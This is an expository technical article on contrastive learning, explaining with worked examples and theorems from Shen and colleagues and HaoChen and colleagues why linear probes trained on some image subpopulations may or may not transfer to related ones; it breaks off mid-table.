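# Why contrastive image representations can fail to transfer linearly to related subpopulations

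## Contrastive learning, linear probes and subpopulation shift

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabeled images. The network, called an encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation. Training moves the representations of two altered copies of the same photograph closer together and those of different photographs further apart. To build a classifier later, one can leave the encoder unchanged and fit a small model, usually a linear one, on its output. This takes far fewer labels than training a whole network.

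A linear classifier trained on contrastive representations can do well on the kinds of image that supplied its labels but badly on closely related ones. For example, a classifier trained on some breeds of dog and cat may get other breeds wrong, and one trained on photographs in which seabirds nearly always appear over water may fail on a seabird in a forest. Breeds and backgrounds like these divide a class into subpopulations, or groups. Subpopulation shift means that the groups present, or their proportions, differ between the training and test data. The encoder's output often contains the information needed to classify the unfamiliar images correctly, but whether a linear classifier uses it depends on how contrastive training has arranged the groups in the representation space and on which groups had labels.

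### The encoder and the InfoNCE loss

The encoder $f$ maps an image $x$ to a vector $f(x)$ of $k$ numbers. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a widely used way to train such an encoder. It was built around a ResNet-50, a standard image network that outputs 2,048 numbers. SimCLR makes two random augmentations of each photograph in a batch by cropping a piece, enlarging it to full size, distorting the colours and blurring the result. The two augmented images form a positive pair, while augmented images from two different photographs form a negative pair. A batch of $N$ photographs yields $2N$ augmented images, so each positive pair comes with $2(N-1)$ negatives, or 16,382 at the largest batch size Chen and colleagues tried, 8,192.

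The usual training objective is the InfoNCE loss, which goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Let $u$ be the representation of one augmented image, $v_0$ that of its positive partner, and $v_1, \dots, v_K$ those of $K$ negatives. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \frac{e^{s(u, v_0)/\tau}}{e^{s(u, v_0)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s(u, v_j)/\tau}}$$

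Here $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and the temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant. The fraction is the probability that a classifier would assign to the true partner among $K+1$ candidates, and the loss is the cross-entropy of that prediction.

To see the effect of the temperature $\tau$, suppose the partner has similarity 0.9 and two negatives have similarity 0.1 each. With $\tau = 0.5$, the partner gets probability 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. With $\tau = 0.1$, the probability exceeds 0.999 and the loss falls below 0.001. At low temperatures, pairs that already rank correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute almost nothing to the loss, and training concentrates on negatives that are nearly as similar as the partner.

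The contrastive loss does not use class labels. Photographs of two different Brittany spaniels form a negative pair, as do photographs of a Brittany and a Persian cat, and the loss penalises similarity in both cases. If the representations of different dogs still end up close together, the cause must be the images and the augmentations.

SimCLR and *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) differ in two ways that matter when comparing their results. SimCLR places a small network, the projection head, between the encoder and the loss, and discards it after training. *Beyond Separability* keeps the projection head and uses its output as the representation, because this improved accuracy considerably. It also uses the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE that is easier to analyse mathematically.

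### The linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier on top of the frozen encoder. It has one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$, computes the score $w_c \cdot f(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest score. The weights together are the head. Fitting them is an easy problem, typically logistic regression on labelled images. For their mathematical analysis, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, use a squared loss with a penalty on large weights instead. If $W$ is the matrix with one row of weights per class, $\ell$ the loss on a single image and $P_S$ the distribution of labelled images, the head minimises

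$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_S}\big[\ell(W f(x),\, y_x)\big] + \eta\,\|W\|_F^2$$

where $y_x$ is the label of $x$ and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Because the head is so simple, researchers treat its test accuracy as a measure of the representation. SimCLR is known partly for its probe accuracy. A probe on its largest encoder reached 76.5% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels throughout. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still treats pre-training an encoder and then fitting a light head as a standard pipeline, alongside fine-tuning, which also changes the encoder's weights.

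However, the ImageNet figure comes from test images of the same kinds as the labelled ones, so it does not measure how well the head would do on groups that had no labels.

### Separability does not imply transferability

HaoChen and colleagues distinguish two properties of a representation using an example with four groups: Brittany dogs, Persian cats, Bulldogs and Tabby cats. The encoder trains on unlabelled images of all four. A linear head is then fitted to classify dogs and cats using labels for only the Brittanys and Persians, the source groups, and tested on the Bulldogs and Tabbies, the target groups. The representation is linearly separable if some linear head can tell the groups apart when it has labels for all of them. It is linearly transferable if a head fitted on source labels alone also predicts the classes of the target groups.

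To illustrate the gap with invented coordinates, suppose the representation has two dimensions and each group forms a tight cluster, with the Brittanys at (1, 1) and the Persians at (−1, 1). The widest-margin boundary between them is the vertical axis, so points with a positive first coordinate are classified as dogs and those with a negative one as cats. The table shows three ways training might have placed the other two groups.

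| Layout | Bulldogs | Tabbies | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Does one line separate all dogs from all cats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Displaced | (−0.5, −1) | (−2.5, −1) | 100% | 50% | Yes, a slanted one |
| Flipped | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 100% | 0% | No |

All three layouts are linearly separable in HaoChen and colleagues' sense, which concerns the four groups. Assigning each image to the nearest group centre is a linear rule, and with labels for every group it would classify each breed correctly. Only the aligned layout is transferable, but source accuracy can't distinguish it from the other two because it is perfect for all three.

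The two failing layouts also need different fixes. In the displaced layout, a good linear dog-or-cat head exists but the source labels do not determine it, so a few labelled Bulldogs and Tabbies would be enough to find it. In the flipped layout, no single line separates dogs from cats whatever the labels, so a linear classifier would have to learn the breeds separately.

Shen and colleagues show that contrastive training can produce the flipped layout. Their toy model contains clocks and butterflies, each as a sketch and as a photo, and training with some augmentations arranges them this way. A linear head fitted on the sketches then mislabels every photo.

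### When the test groups have no labels

Subpopulation shift covers quite different situations. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe training and test data as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the labelled training data and $q_g$ its share at test time. In the Brittany example, $p_g$ is zero for the Bulldogs and Tabbies and positive for the other two groups. Yang and colleagues call this case attribute generalisation, where an attribute is any property other than class that splits a class into groups.

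Two of the three datasets that recur in work on this problem, Living-17 and Entity-30, come from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020). *BREEDS* groups ImageNet's classes into broader ones and splits the original classes within each between source and target.

- **Living-17** has 17 classes of animal with four groups each, two source and two target. For dogs the source groups are bloodhounds and Pekinese and the target groups Great Pyrenees and papillons. (Persian cats are a target group here, unlike in the example above.)
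- **Entity-30** has 30 broader classes, with four source and four target groups each. "Carnivore" includes a ferret among its source groups, while its target groups are all dogs.
- **DomainNet**, from Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, has about 0.6 million images of 345 kinds of object in six styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. The attribute is the style. Shen and colleagues use 40 of the classes and four of the styles, which gives 12 source-target combinations.

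Style and breed are somewhat different kinds of attribute. A sketched dog and a sketched cat share visible pencil lines, whereas a bloodhound and an Egyptian cat have no particular feature in common except that both are source groups. In Living-17, the "attribute" is therefore little more than a label for whether a breed is in the source or the target.

Linear probes transfer only partly on these benchmarks. HaoChen and colleagues fitted a probe on source labels, and it classified 54.7% of target images correctly on Living-17 and 46.4% on Entity-30, where random guessing would get about 6% and 3%. Networks trained without contrastive learning also have difficulty with these shifts. When Santurkar and colleagues trained ordinary networks end to end with source labels, accuracy fell by more than 30% on the target groups in most cases.

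HaoChen and colleagues pre-trained on source and target images together and withheld only the target labels. This matches their theory, in which the encoder trains on all the groups and the head on the source groups alone. Shen and colleagues' theory makes the same assumption, and for DomainNet, Living-17 and Entity-30 they also pre-trained on both source and target images. In their experiments, though, they fine-tuned the encoder along with the head, so their 75.1% on Living-17 is not a probe accuracy. Comparing it with HaoChen and colleagues' 54.7% would be misleading, especially since the two teams used different contrastive algorithms.

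Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, trained every encoder on the source training set alone, without any target images. This is a different and in one respect harder setting, because nothing in training determines where the encoder will place a Bulldog. The theory does not cover this setting, so a failure there is not evidence against it.

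### When some groups are rare

In the other main situation, every group has labels, so all the $p_g$ are positive, but some are tiny. The groups are imbalanced in such a way that one value of the attribute occurs with one class in most of the training data, though it does not define that class. Such an attribute is spurious. A classifier that relies on it will be right most of the time but wrong on the groups where this association fails.

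The standard test cases are Waterbirds and CelebA, as set up in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Waterbirds images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 56 show waterbirds on land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the spurious attribute. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

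Like the dogs and cats example, both datasets have four groups, formed by two classes with two attribute values each. The difference is which groups come with labels, and how many. Real datasets also combine several problems. For example, Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance.

Whether pre-training covers the test groups depends on the dataset used. The Waterbirds training images include all four groups, as the theory assumes, although 56 images are few for learning to represent a group contrastively. Other pre-training datasets, such as ImageNet, contain none of these composite images. Sagawa and colleagues did not test either case, since they trained their networks with labels, starting from existing weights, and used no contrastive learning on these datasets.

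### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a failure on a rare group almost completely. Imagine a classifier tested on 1,000 bird images in proportions close to those of the Waterbirds training set:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 730 | 723 | 99% |
| Waterbirds on water | 220 | 213 | 97% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 4 | 40% |
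| **All** | **1,000** | **972** | **97.2%** |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, in this case 40%. Overall accuracy on any mixture of the same four groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy, whatever the proportions. With all four groups equally common, this classifier would score 79%.

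Sagawa and colleagues gave each class equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set, because ten images are too few to measure a group's accuracy reliably. They calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data. Their conventionally trained networks had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%, the latter below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the training images, the networks were at least 99.9% accurate in every group, including the rare ones.

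## How image augmentations determine where groups are placed

Augmentations can make different images look alike. A small crop of a clock face with the colours removed can look much the same whether it came from a sketch or a photo. The encoder has to give near-identical images near-identical representations. The positive-pair graph records how often augmentations produce such overlaps, and it can be used to calculate the representation that training would ideally reach.

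### The positive-pair graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, introduced this graph under the name "augmentation graph". Each node is an augmented image. The weight of the edge between $x$ and $x'$ is the probability that two independent augmentations of a random original image $\bar x$ turn out to be $x$ and $x'$:

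$$w(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)\,\mathcal{A}(x'\mid\bar x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that augmenting $\bar x$ gives $x$. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog normally have almost zero weight, because no single original image could produce both. Two crops that differ only by a slight colour change have a positive weight.

The nodes are all the augmented images that could be produced from the whole population of images, not just from the training set. Two training photographs almost never share an augmented image, so a graph of the training set alone would have hardly any edges. In the population, two French bulldogs that look very different can be connected through a long chain of other bulldogs, each similar to the next. Nobody could construct this graph for real photographs. The theory uses it to work out which representations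 achieve a low loss, and an encoder trained on a sample of images approximates them.

### Why the features are eigenvectors

HaoChen and colleagues paired the graph with the spectral contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\big)^2\big]$$

The images $x$ and $x^+$ form a positive pair, while $x$ and $x^-$ are independent draws. The first term rewards large inner products within positive pairs, and the second penalises large positive or negative inner products between unrelated images. InfoNCE has a similar first term, but it uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials in place of this loss's average of squares.

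The squares make the loss easy to analyse. Let $w(x)$ be the total weight of the edges at $x$, and let $\bar A$ be the normalised adjacency matrix, with entries $w(x,x')/\sqrt{w(x)w(x')}$. Let $F$ be the matrix whose row for image $x$ is $\sqrt{w(x)}\,f(x)$. Then

$$\big\|\bar A - FF^\top\big\|_F^2 = \sum_{x,x'}\left[\frac{w(x,x')^2}{w(x)w(x')} - 2\,w(x,x')\,f(x)^\top f(x') + w(x)w(x')\big(f(x)^\top f(x')\big)^2\right]$$

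The first term in the sum does not involve $f$. The second contains $w(x,x')$, the probability of drawing $x$ and $x'$ as a positive pair, so summing it gives the first half of the loss. The third contains $w(x)w(x')$, the probability of drawing them independently, so summing it gives the second half. The loss is therefore the squared distance between $\bar A$ and $FF^\top$, apart from a constant, and minimising it means factorising the adjacency matrix as well as possible.

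$F$ has only $k$ columns, one per feature, so it usually can't factorise $\bar A$ exactly. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the best approximation keeps the $k$ largest eigenvalues of $\bar A$ and discards the rest. An eigenvector of $\bar A$ is a list of numbers, one per image, that multiplying by $\bar A$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. When the eigenvalue is large, strongly connected images tend to have similar numbers. The optimal features are the top $k$ eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, up to a rotation. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the discarded eigenvalues.

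Most encoders are trained with other losses, but the result seems to hold for them too. *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* (2023) proves that InfoNCE is also equivalent to spectral clustering, a classical method that groups the nodes of a graph using its eigenvectors. In *Contextures*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the eigenvector result to a wide range of training methods. They tested it on a small table of abalone measurements, for which they could compute the top 128 eigenfunctions exactly. A network trained with a related, non-contrastive loss matched these with a correlation score of up to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Making the network wider helped only up to a point, which they attributed to the difficulty of optimising larger networks. This check isn't feasible for an encoder of photographs, so the eigenvectors are best treated as the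 target of training rather than its exact result.

### Clocks and butterflies

The toy model of clocks and butterflies from Shen and colleagues uses a graph small enough to solve by hand. It has one node for each of four groups: clock sketches, butterfly sketches, clock photos and butterfly photos. The sketches are the source and the photos are the target. Augmentations can move an image from one group to another. A crop that keeps 8% of the picture may leave too little to identify the object, and colour distortion can hide the difference between a photo and a sketch. Let $\rho'$ be the probability that an augmentation leaves the group unchanged, $\alpha'$ the probability that it changes only the attribute (here the style), $\beta'$ only the class, and $\gamma'$ both.

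A positive pair involves two augmentations, so its probabilities combine two such steps. With the weights rescaled so that those at each node sum to 1, as they do in $\bar A$, the connection strengths are

$$\begin{aligned}\rho &= \rho'^2+\alpha'^2+\beta'^2+\gamma'^2, & \alpha &= 2(\rho'\alpha'+\beta'\gamma'),\\ \beta &= 2(\rho'\beta'+\alpha'\gamma'), & \gamma &= 2(\rho'\gamma'+\alpha'\beta').\end{aligned}$$

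Suppose an augmentation leaves the group unchanged 75.7% of the time, changes only the style 9.6% of the time, only the class 13.0% and both 1.7%. This gives $\rho=0.60$, $\alpha=0.15$, $\beta=0.20$ and $\gamma=0.05$. So 40% of positive pairs connect two different groups, even though about three quarters of augmentations leave the group unchanged. $\gamma$ would be positive even if no single augmentation changed both properties, because one augmentation can change the class of one copy while another changes the style of the other.

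Each entry of $\bar A$ is the connection strength between the row's group and the column's group. With the groups in the order clock sketch, butterfly sketch, clock photo, butterfly photo, the matrix is

$$\bar A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.60 & 0.20 & 0.15 & 0.05\\ 0.20 & 0.60 & 0.05 & 0.15\\ 0.15 & 0.05 & 0.60 & 0.20\\ 0.05 & 0.15 & 0.20 & 0.60\end{bmatrix}$$

Its eigenvectors are the same for any values of the four strengths:

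| Direction | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ρ + α + β + γ | 1.00 |
| Attribute | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | ρ + β − α − γ | 0.60 |
| Class | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | ρ + α − β − γ | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | ρ + γ − α − β | 0.30 |

The class row can be checked by multiplying the first row of the matrix by (1, −1, 1, −1), which gives 0.60 − 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.50.

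Shen and colleagues give the encoder three features. It keeps the constant, attribute and class directions and drops the mixed one, which leaves an error of 0.30² = 0.09, whereas dropping the class direction would leave 0.50² = 0.25. The constant feature is the same for every image, so it doesn't help classification. The other two features place the groups at the corners of a rectangle, with the attribute coordinate at ±0.775 (the square root of 0.60) and the class coordinate at ±0.707 (the square root of 0.50).

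The two kinds of sketch differ only in the class coordinate, so a linear head trained on them puts all its weight on that coordinate. Clock photos have the same class coordinate as clock sketches, and the head labels every photo correctly without being trained on any labelled photos, even though clock sketches are closer to butterfly sketches (a distance of 1.41) than to clock photos (1.55).

### The same graph with the photos relabelled

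Exchanging α and γ gives α = 0.05 and γ = 0.15. A clock sketch is then more likely to form a positive pair with a butterfly photo than with a clock photo. The attribute eigenvalue stays at 0.60, but the class eigenvalue falls to 0.30 and the mixed eigenvalue rises to 0.50. An encoder with three features therefore keeps the mixed direction and drops the class direction.

| Group | Attribute coordinate | Mixed coordinate |
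|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | 0.775 | 0.707 |
| Butterfly sketch | 0.775 | −0.707 |
| Clock photo | −0.775 | −0.707 |
| Butterfly photo | −0.775 | 0.707 |

A head trained on the sketches puts all its weight on the mixed coordinate and gets every photo wrong. This is the flipped layout from the dogs and cats example, or XOR ("exclusive or") pattern. The clocks are at opposite corners, and so are the butterflies. The two clocks have the same average position as the two butterflies, so any linear score has the same average over both classes. It therefore cannot be positive for both clocks and negative for both butterflies, whichever groups have labels.

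The two cases are the same graph with the names of the two photos exchanged, because exchanging α and γ has the same effect on the matrix. Contrastive training does not use the names, so in both cases it produces the same four points and the sketch-trained head gives the same answers, but the correct answers differ.

No measurement of the graph or the representation, including general measures of connectivity, can therefore distinguish success from failure here without some information about the target classes. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) bounds the gap between pre-training and downstream performance using the two largest eigenvalues of the graph. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) analyses a similar block matrix for models that learn from partly hidden inputs, and likewise treats a smaller second eigenvalue as a sign of better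 connectivity. But in the clock example, all four eigenvalues are the same in both cases, while accuracy on photos is 100% in one and zero in the other.

How plausible is the bad case? The formulas for the connection strengths give

$$\alpha-\gamma = 2(\rho'-\beta')(\alpha'-\gamma')$$

If an augmentation usually leaves the group unchanged, the first bracket is positive. The sign then depends on whether a single augmentation is more likely to change the style alone than to change both style and class. For clocks and butterflies, changing the style alone seems clearly more likely, since turning a clock photo into a butterfly sketch also means changing the content. The condition is less obvious when the attribute is something like breed, because a crop may keep features that two breeds of dog don't share. Shen and colleagues' estimates on Living-17 and DomainNet satisfied the condition.

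### What a fourth feature changes

A representation large enough to keep every feature may still not solve the problem. With all the features, $FF^\top$ equals $\bar A$ exactly, so the inner product of two images' representations is their connection strength, up to a common scale. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen et al.) works through this case as a warm-up to its main proof.

A class-mean head, which uses the average representation of each source class as that class's weights, therefore scores an image by its connection to the clock sketches minus its connection to the butterfly sketches. A clock photo is connected to the clock sketches with strength α and to the butterfly sketches with strength γ, so it scores α − γ. A clock sketch scores ρ − β. The head classifies an image as a clock if its score is positive, and butterflies get the same scores with the sign reversed. In this example, a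 max-margin head fitted on the sketches has the same decision boundary.

| Case | Features | Clock sketch | Clock photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.15, γ = 0.05 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| α = 0.15, γ = 0.05 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| α = 0.05, γ = 0.15 | 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| α = 0.05, γ = 0.15 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The fourth feature makes the head more confident on sketches in both cases, but it does not correct the photos in the bad case. In the good case, it reduces the score of a clock photo from 0.25 to 0.10. The class and mixed directions agree perfectly on sketches, so a head trained on sketches uses both. On photos, the mixed direction pushes the score toward the wrong class, and the clock photo is still classified correctly only because the class direction has a larger eigenvalue. Rescaling all four features to equal variance would make the two directions cancel, and a clock photo would score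 zero.

The fourth feature makes the class direction available again, so with labels for all four groups one could find a head that is right everywhere. HaoChen and colleagues' 2021 theorem guarantees something similar for real graphs. Let ε be the lowest error any classifier could achieve when predicting an image's class from an augmented copy. For each way of dividing the graph into $\lfloor k/2\rfloor$ parts, find the largest share of any part's edge weight that leaves that part. Let φ be the smallest such value across all divisions, so that φ is large when the graph does not split cleanly into that many pieces. If there are at least twice as many features as classes, the best linear head has an error of at most about ε/φ², ignoring constants and logarithms. With two classes the theorem requires four features, and the clock example shows why three can be too few. However, the theorem concerns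 the best head for the whole population, and training on source labels alone may produce a different one.

α and β also affect the scores differently. Suppose γ exceeds β but not α, as when ρ = 0.60, α = 0.20, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.15. The attribute direction now has the smallest eigenvalue, so a three-feature encoder drops it and keeps the mixed direction. A clock sketch scores 0.55 and a clock photo 0.05. The head still classifies photos correctly, but with one eleventh of the margin it has on sketches, and noise in a less tidy dataset could easily reverse the prediction.

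*Connect Later* (2024) reports this ordering, with measured γ greater than β, on iWildCam, a dataset of animal photographs from automatic cameras in different places. Contrastive pre-training helps far less there than on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. Comparing two datasets cannot establish that the ordering causes this difference, and the four-group model predicts a small margin in this case, which does not necessarily lead to wrong answers.

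### Many images per group

Real groups contain many images with different connections. To model this, Shen and colleagues used a stochastic block model, a standard type of random graph. Their model has $r$ classes and two attribute values, with $n$ images in each group. An edge joins two images with probability ρ if they share both class and attribute, α if they share only class, β if they share only attribute, and γ if they share neither. All edges are independent. A positive pair consists of the two images joined by a randomly chosen edge.

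Their theorem assumes that ρ is larger than both α and β, and that both of these are larger than γ. The encoder has $r+1$ features, and the head minimises the squared loss on source labels with penalty strength $\eta$, which must be below $(\alpha-\gamma)/(8r\rho)$. If $n$ is at least of order $r/\min\{\alpha-\gamma,\,\beta-\gamma\}^2$, then with probability at least 0.999

$$\text{target error} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta^4\,(\min\{\alpha,\beta\}-\gamma)^2\,n}\right)\cdot \mathrm{poly}(r)$$

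where $\mathrm{poly}(r)$ is some polynomial in the number of classes.

The proof starts from the average graph, in which every edge has its expected weight. This graph has the same kinds of eigenvector as the clock example, so a head trained on the source classifies every target image correctly. The proof then has to show that the random differences between a drawn graph and the average one do not change the top eigenvectors too much. The random part of the matrix grows only like $\sqrt n$, while the gap between the eigenvalues that the encoder keeps and those it drops grows like $n$, so with enough images per group the gap is much larger than the random part. The gap depends on α − γ and β − γ, so small differences between the connection strengths require more data.

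The theorem gives a very weak numerical guarantee. With the strengths from the first clock example, the penalty must be below about 0.01. With a penalty that small, the bound on the error falls below 100% only when each group has more than about 8.5 billion images, even if we ignore the unstated constant and the polynomial. The theorem is useful because it identifies the conditions under which the error vanishes as groups grow.

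The appendix extends the result to $m$ attribute values. The average graph then has one constant direction, $m-1$ attribute directions, $r-1$ class directions and $(m-1)(r-1)$ mixed ones, so the encoder needs $r+m-1$ features to keep all but the mixed directions. For 40 classes in four styles, it would need 43 features for 160 groups. The gap between the class and mixed eigenvalues is $nm(\alpha-\gamma)$, so it widens with each additional style, at least if every new style is as well connected as the old ones. Shen and colleagues think the extension suggests that a single encoder pre-trained on many domains could transfer between all of them.

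The block model treats all images in a group as interchangeable and all groups as equally large. Shen and colleagues call their setup "highly stylized", and HaoChen and colleagues object in *Beyond Separability* that real graphs probably lack the symmetry it depends on. HaoChen and colleagues' theorem covers much more general graphs and has no condition on β, which is consistent with the α − γ score above.

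### Transfer without attribute-invariant features

In the clock example the encoder keeps the attribute as its strongest useful feature, whereas earlier work on transfer between domains aimed for the opposite. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained an encoder together with two classifiers, one predicting the class of source images and the other whether an image came from the source or the target. They adjusted the encoder to help the first classifier and hinder the second, so that the features would carry information about the class but not the domain.

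The method, known as DANN, follows from a theoretical bound. Leaving out terms for limited sample size, the error on the target is at most the sum of

- the error on the source,
- a measure of how distinguishable the two sets of features are, and
- the combined error, on source and target together, of the best single classifier for both.

In practice, one estimates the second quantity by training a classifier to tell source from target. If the classifier's error rate is $e$, the estimated distance is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right.

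In the first clock example, the attribute coordinate separates sketches from photos perfectly and the distance is 2. The bound is then useless because it allows any target error, even though the actual target error is zero. Shen and colleagues prove that this also happens in the block model. Under the conditions of their main theorem, some linear classifier on the contrastive features can tell source from target with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Class and attribute are interchangeable in the model, so the proof is essentially the same as before. A head trained to tell sketches from photos using only clocks also works on butterflies. Features from a real encoder showed the same tendency. On DomainNet, Shen and colleagues could predict an image's domain with 8% error from contrastive features and 14% from DANN's.

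Invariant features are not sufficient for transfer either. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample on the number line. Source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those in the upper half belong to class 1. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those in the lower half belong to class 1. Assigning class 1 to every point between −½ and 1½ classifies both groups correctly. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes their features indistinguishable, because both are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. But class 1 is still the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any classifier that is right about a source point is wrong about the target point at the same position. Its error rates on the source and target therefore add up to 100%, so a perfect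 source classifier gets every target point wrong.

The third part of the bound accounts for this failure, since some classifier has no errors on either domain before the shift, but none does afterwards. Checking for this requires target labels, which neither DANN nor contrastive training has, and the relabelled clocks fail for much the same reason as Zhao and colleagues' points. DANN matches source classes with target classes by aligning the overall distributions, which may pair the classes wrongly, whereas contrastive training relies on the connections that augmentations create between individual images.

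Shen and colleagues constructed an example in which this matters even though all the methods use the same augmentations. It has two labelled source images and six unlabelled target images, two of which cannot be produced by augmenting either source image. Ordinary supervised training with augmentation does not constrain the predictions for those two, and DANN can swap their classes and still match the distributions perfectly. Both methods therefore have optimal solutions that misclassify a third of the target images, though they may also have optimal solutions that do better. The two images are connected to other target images, which are connected to the source. Contrastive training on all eight images uses these indirect links, and a linear head on its features classifies every target image correctly.

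## When a probe trained on one subpopulation works on another

The transfer result of HaoChen and colleagues requires only certain inequalities between the connections, not the symmetry of the clock example or the block model. They also designed a linear head to go with it.

### Conditions on the connections

The setting extends the example with Brittanys, Persians, Bulldogs and Tabbies to $r$ classes. Class $i$ has a source group $S_i$ and a target group $T_i$, and the unlabelled images may include other groups. The encoder trains on unlabelled images from all the groups, while the head trains only on labelled images from the source groups.

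Let $w(x,B)/w(x)$ be the share of image $x$'s edge weight that goes to images in group $B$. Three numbers describe the graph:

- **ε** is the largest share of any image's edge weight that leaves its own group.
- **s** is the smallest share that any target image sends to the source group of its own class, so $s=\min_i\min_{x\in T_i} w(x,S_i)/w(x)$.
- **κ** measures connectivity inside a group. Any subset with at most half of a group's weight sends at least a share κ of its edge weight to the rest of the group. If κ is tiny, the group almost falls into two pieces.

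The main assumption has two parts:

$$s \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s \;\ge\; c\cdot\max_{i\ne j}\,\max_{x\in T_i}\frac{w(x,S_j)}{w(x)}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and 8 is large enough. Suppose no image sends more than 1% of its edge weight outside its own breed, and every Bulldog image sends at least 0.5% to Brittanys. The first inequality holds easily, since 0.005 is more than eight times 0.01². The second then requires that no Bulldog image sends more than about 0.06% to Persians. It does not limit the weight between Bulldogs and Tabbies, which can take up most of what is left of the 1%.

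In the four-group notation, $s$ is α, the link to the wrong source class is γ, and ε is α + β + γ. The assumption is therefore that α exceeds γ by a constant factor and is not too small compared with ε. Source and target images can look very different as long as a few augmentations connect them.

### A stronger condition from label propagation

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) had earlier analysed subpopulation shift using similar graphs. According to HaoChen and colleagues, its condition compares α with β instead of with γ, so two groups of the same class must be better connected than two classes within the source.

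An example with photos and sketches of dogs and cats shows why this is restrictive. If the task is to tell dogs from cats, with photos as the source and sketches as the target, Cai and colleagues' condition requires dog photos to be more connected to dog sketches than to cat photos. If the task is to tell photos from sketches, with dogs as the source and cats as the target, it requires dog photos to be more connected to cat photos than to dog sketches. The condition can therefore explain transfer in at most one of the two tasks, but contrastive features can support both. Comparing with γ avoids this conflict because dog photos can be more connected to both dog sketches and cat photos than to cat sketches.

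The first clock example also violates the stronger condition, with α = 0.15 and β = 0.20, yet the sketch-trained head classifies every photo correctly. This is consistent with the earlier analysis, because Cai and colleagues studied a different method, which uses a classifier's predictions on unlabelled images as new training labels and may well need a stronger condition.

### Preconditioned feature averaging

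HaoChen and colleagues call their head preconditioned feature averaging, or PFA. Computing it takes three steps:

1. Estimate the matrix $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x)^\top]$ from unlabelled images of all groups. They call this the covariance matrix, although it does not subtract the mean.
2. For each class $i$, compute $b_i$, the average representation of its source images multiplied by the class's share of the source data. With equally common classes, the multiplication makes no difference to the predictions.
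3. Choose a whole number $t\ge 1$ and assign an image to the class with the highest score:

$$g_t(x)=\arg\max_i\; f(x)^\top\,\Sigma^{\,t-1}\,b_i$$

With $t=1$, the matrix disappears and PFA is the class-mean head. Each further multiplication by Σ gives more weight to directions in which the representations vary a lot. Whitening does the opposite, since it gives all directions equal variance.

The first clock example shows why this can help. Its class direction has eigenvalue 0.50 and its mixed direction 0.30. The two directions contribute with the same sign on sketches and opposite signs on photos, so a clock sketch scores $(0.50^t+0.30^t)/2$ and a clock photo scores $(0.50^t-0.30^t)/2$.

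| $t$ | Clock sketch | Clock photo | Photo score relative to sketch score |
|---|---|---|---|
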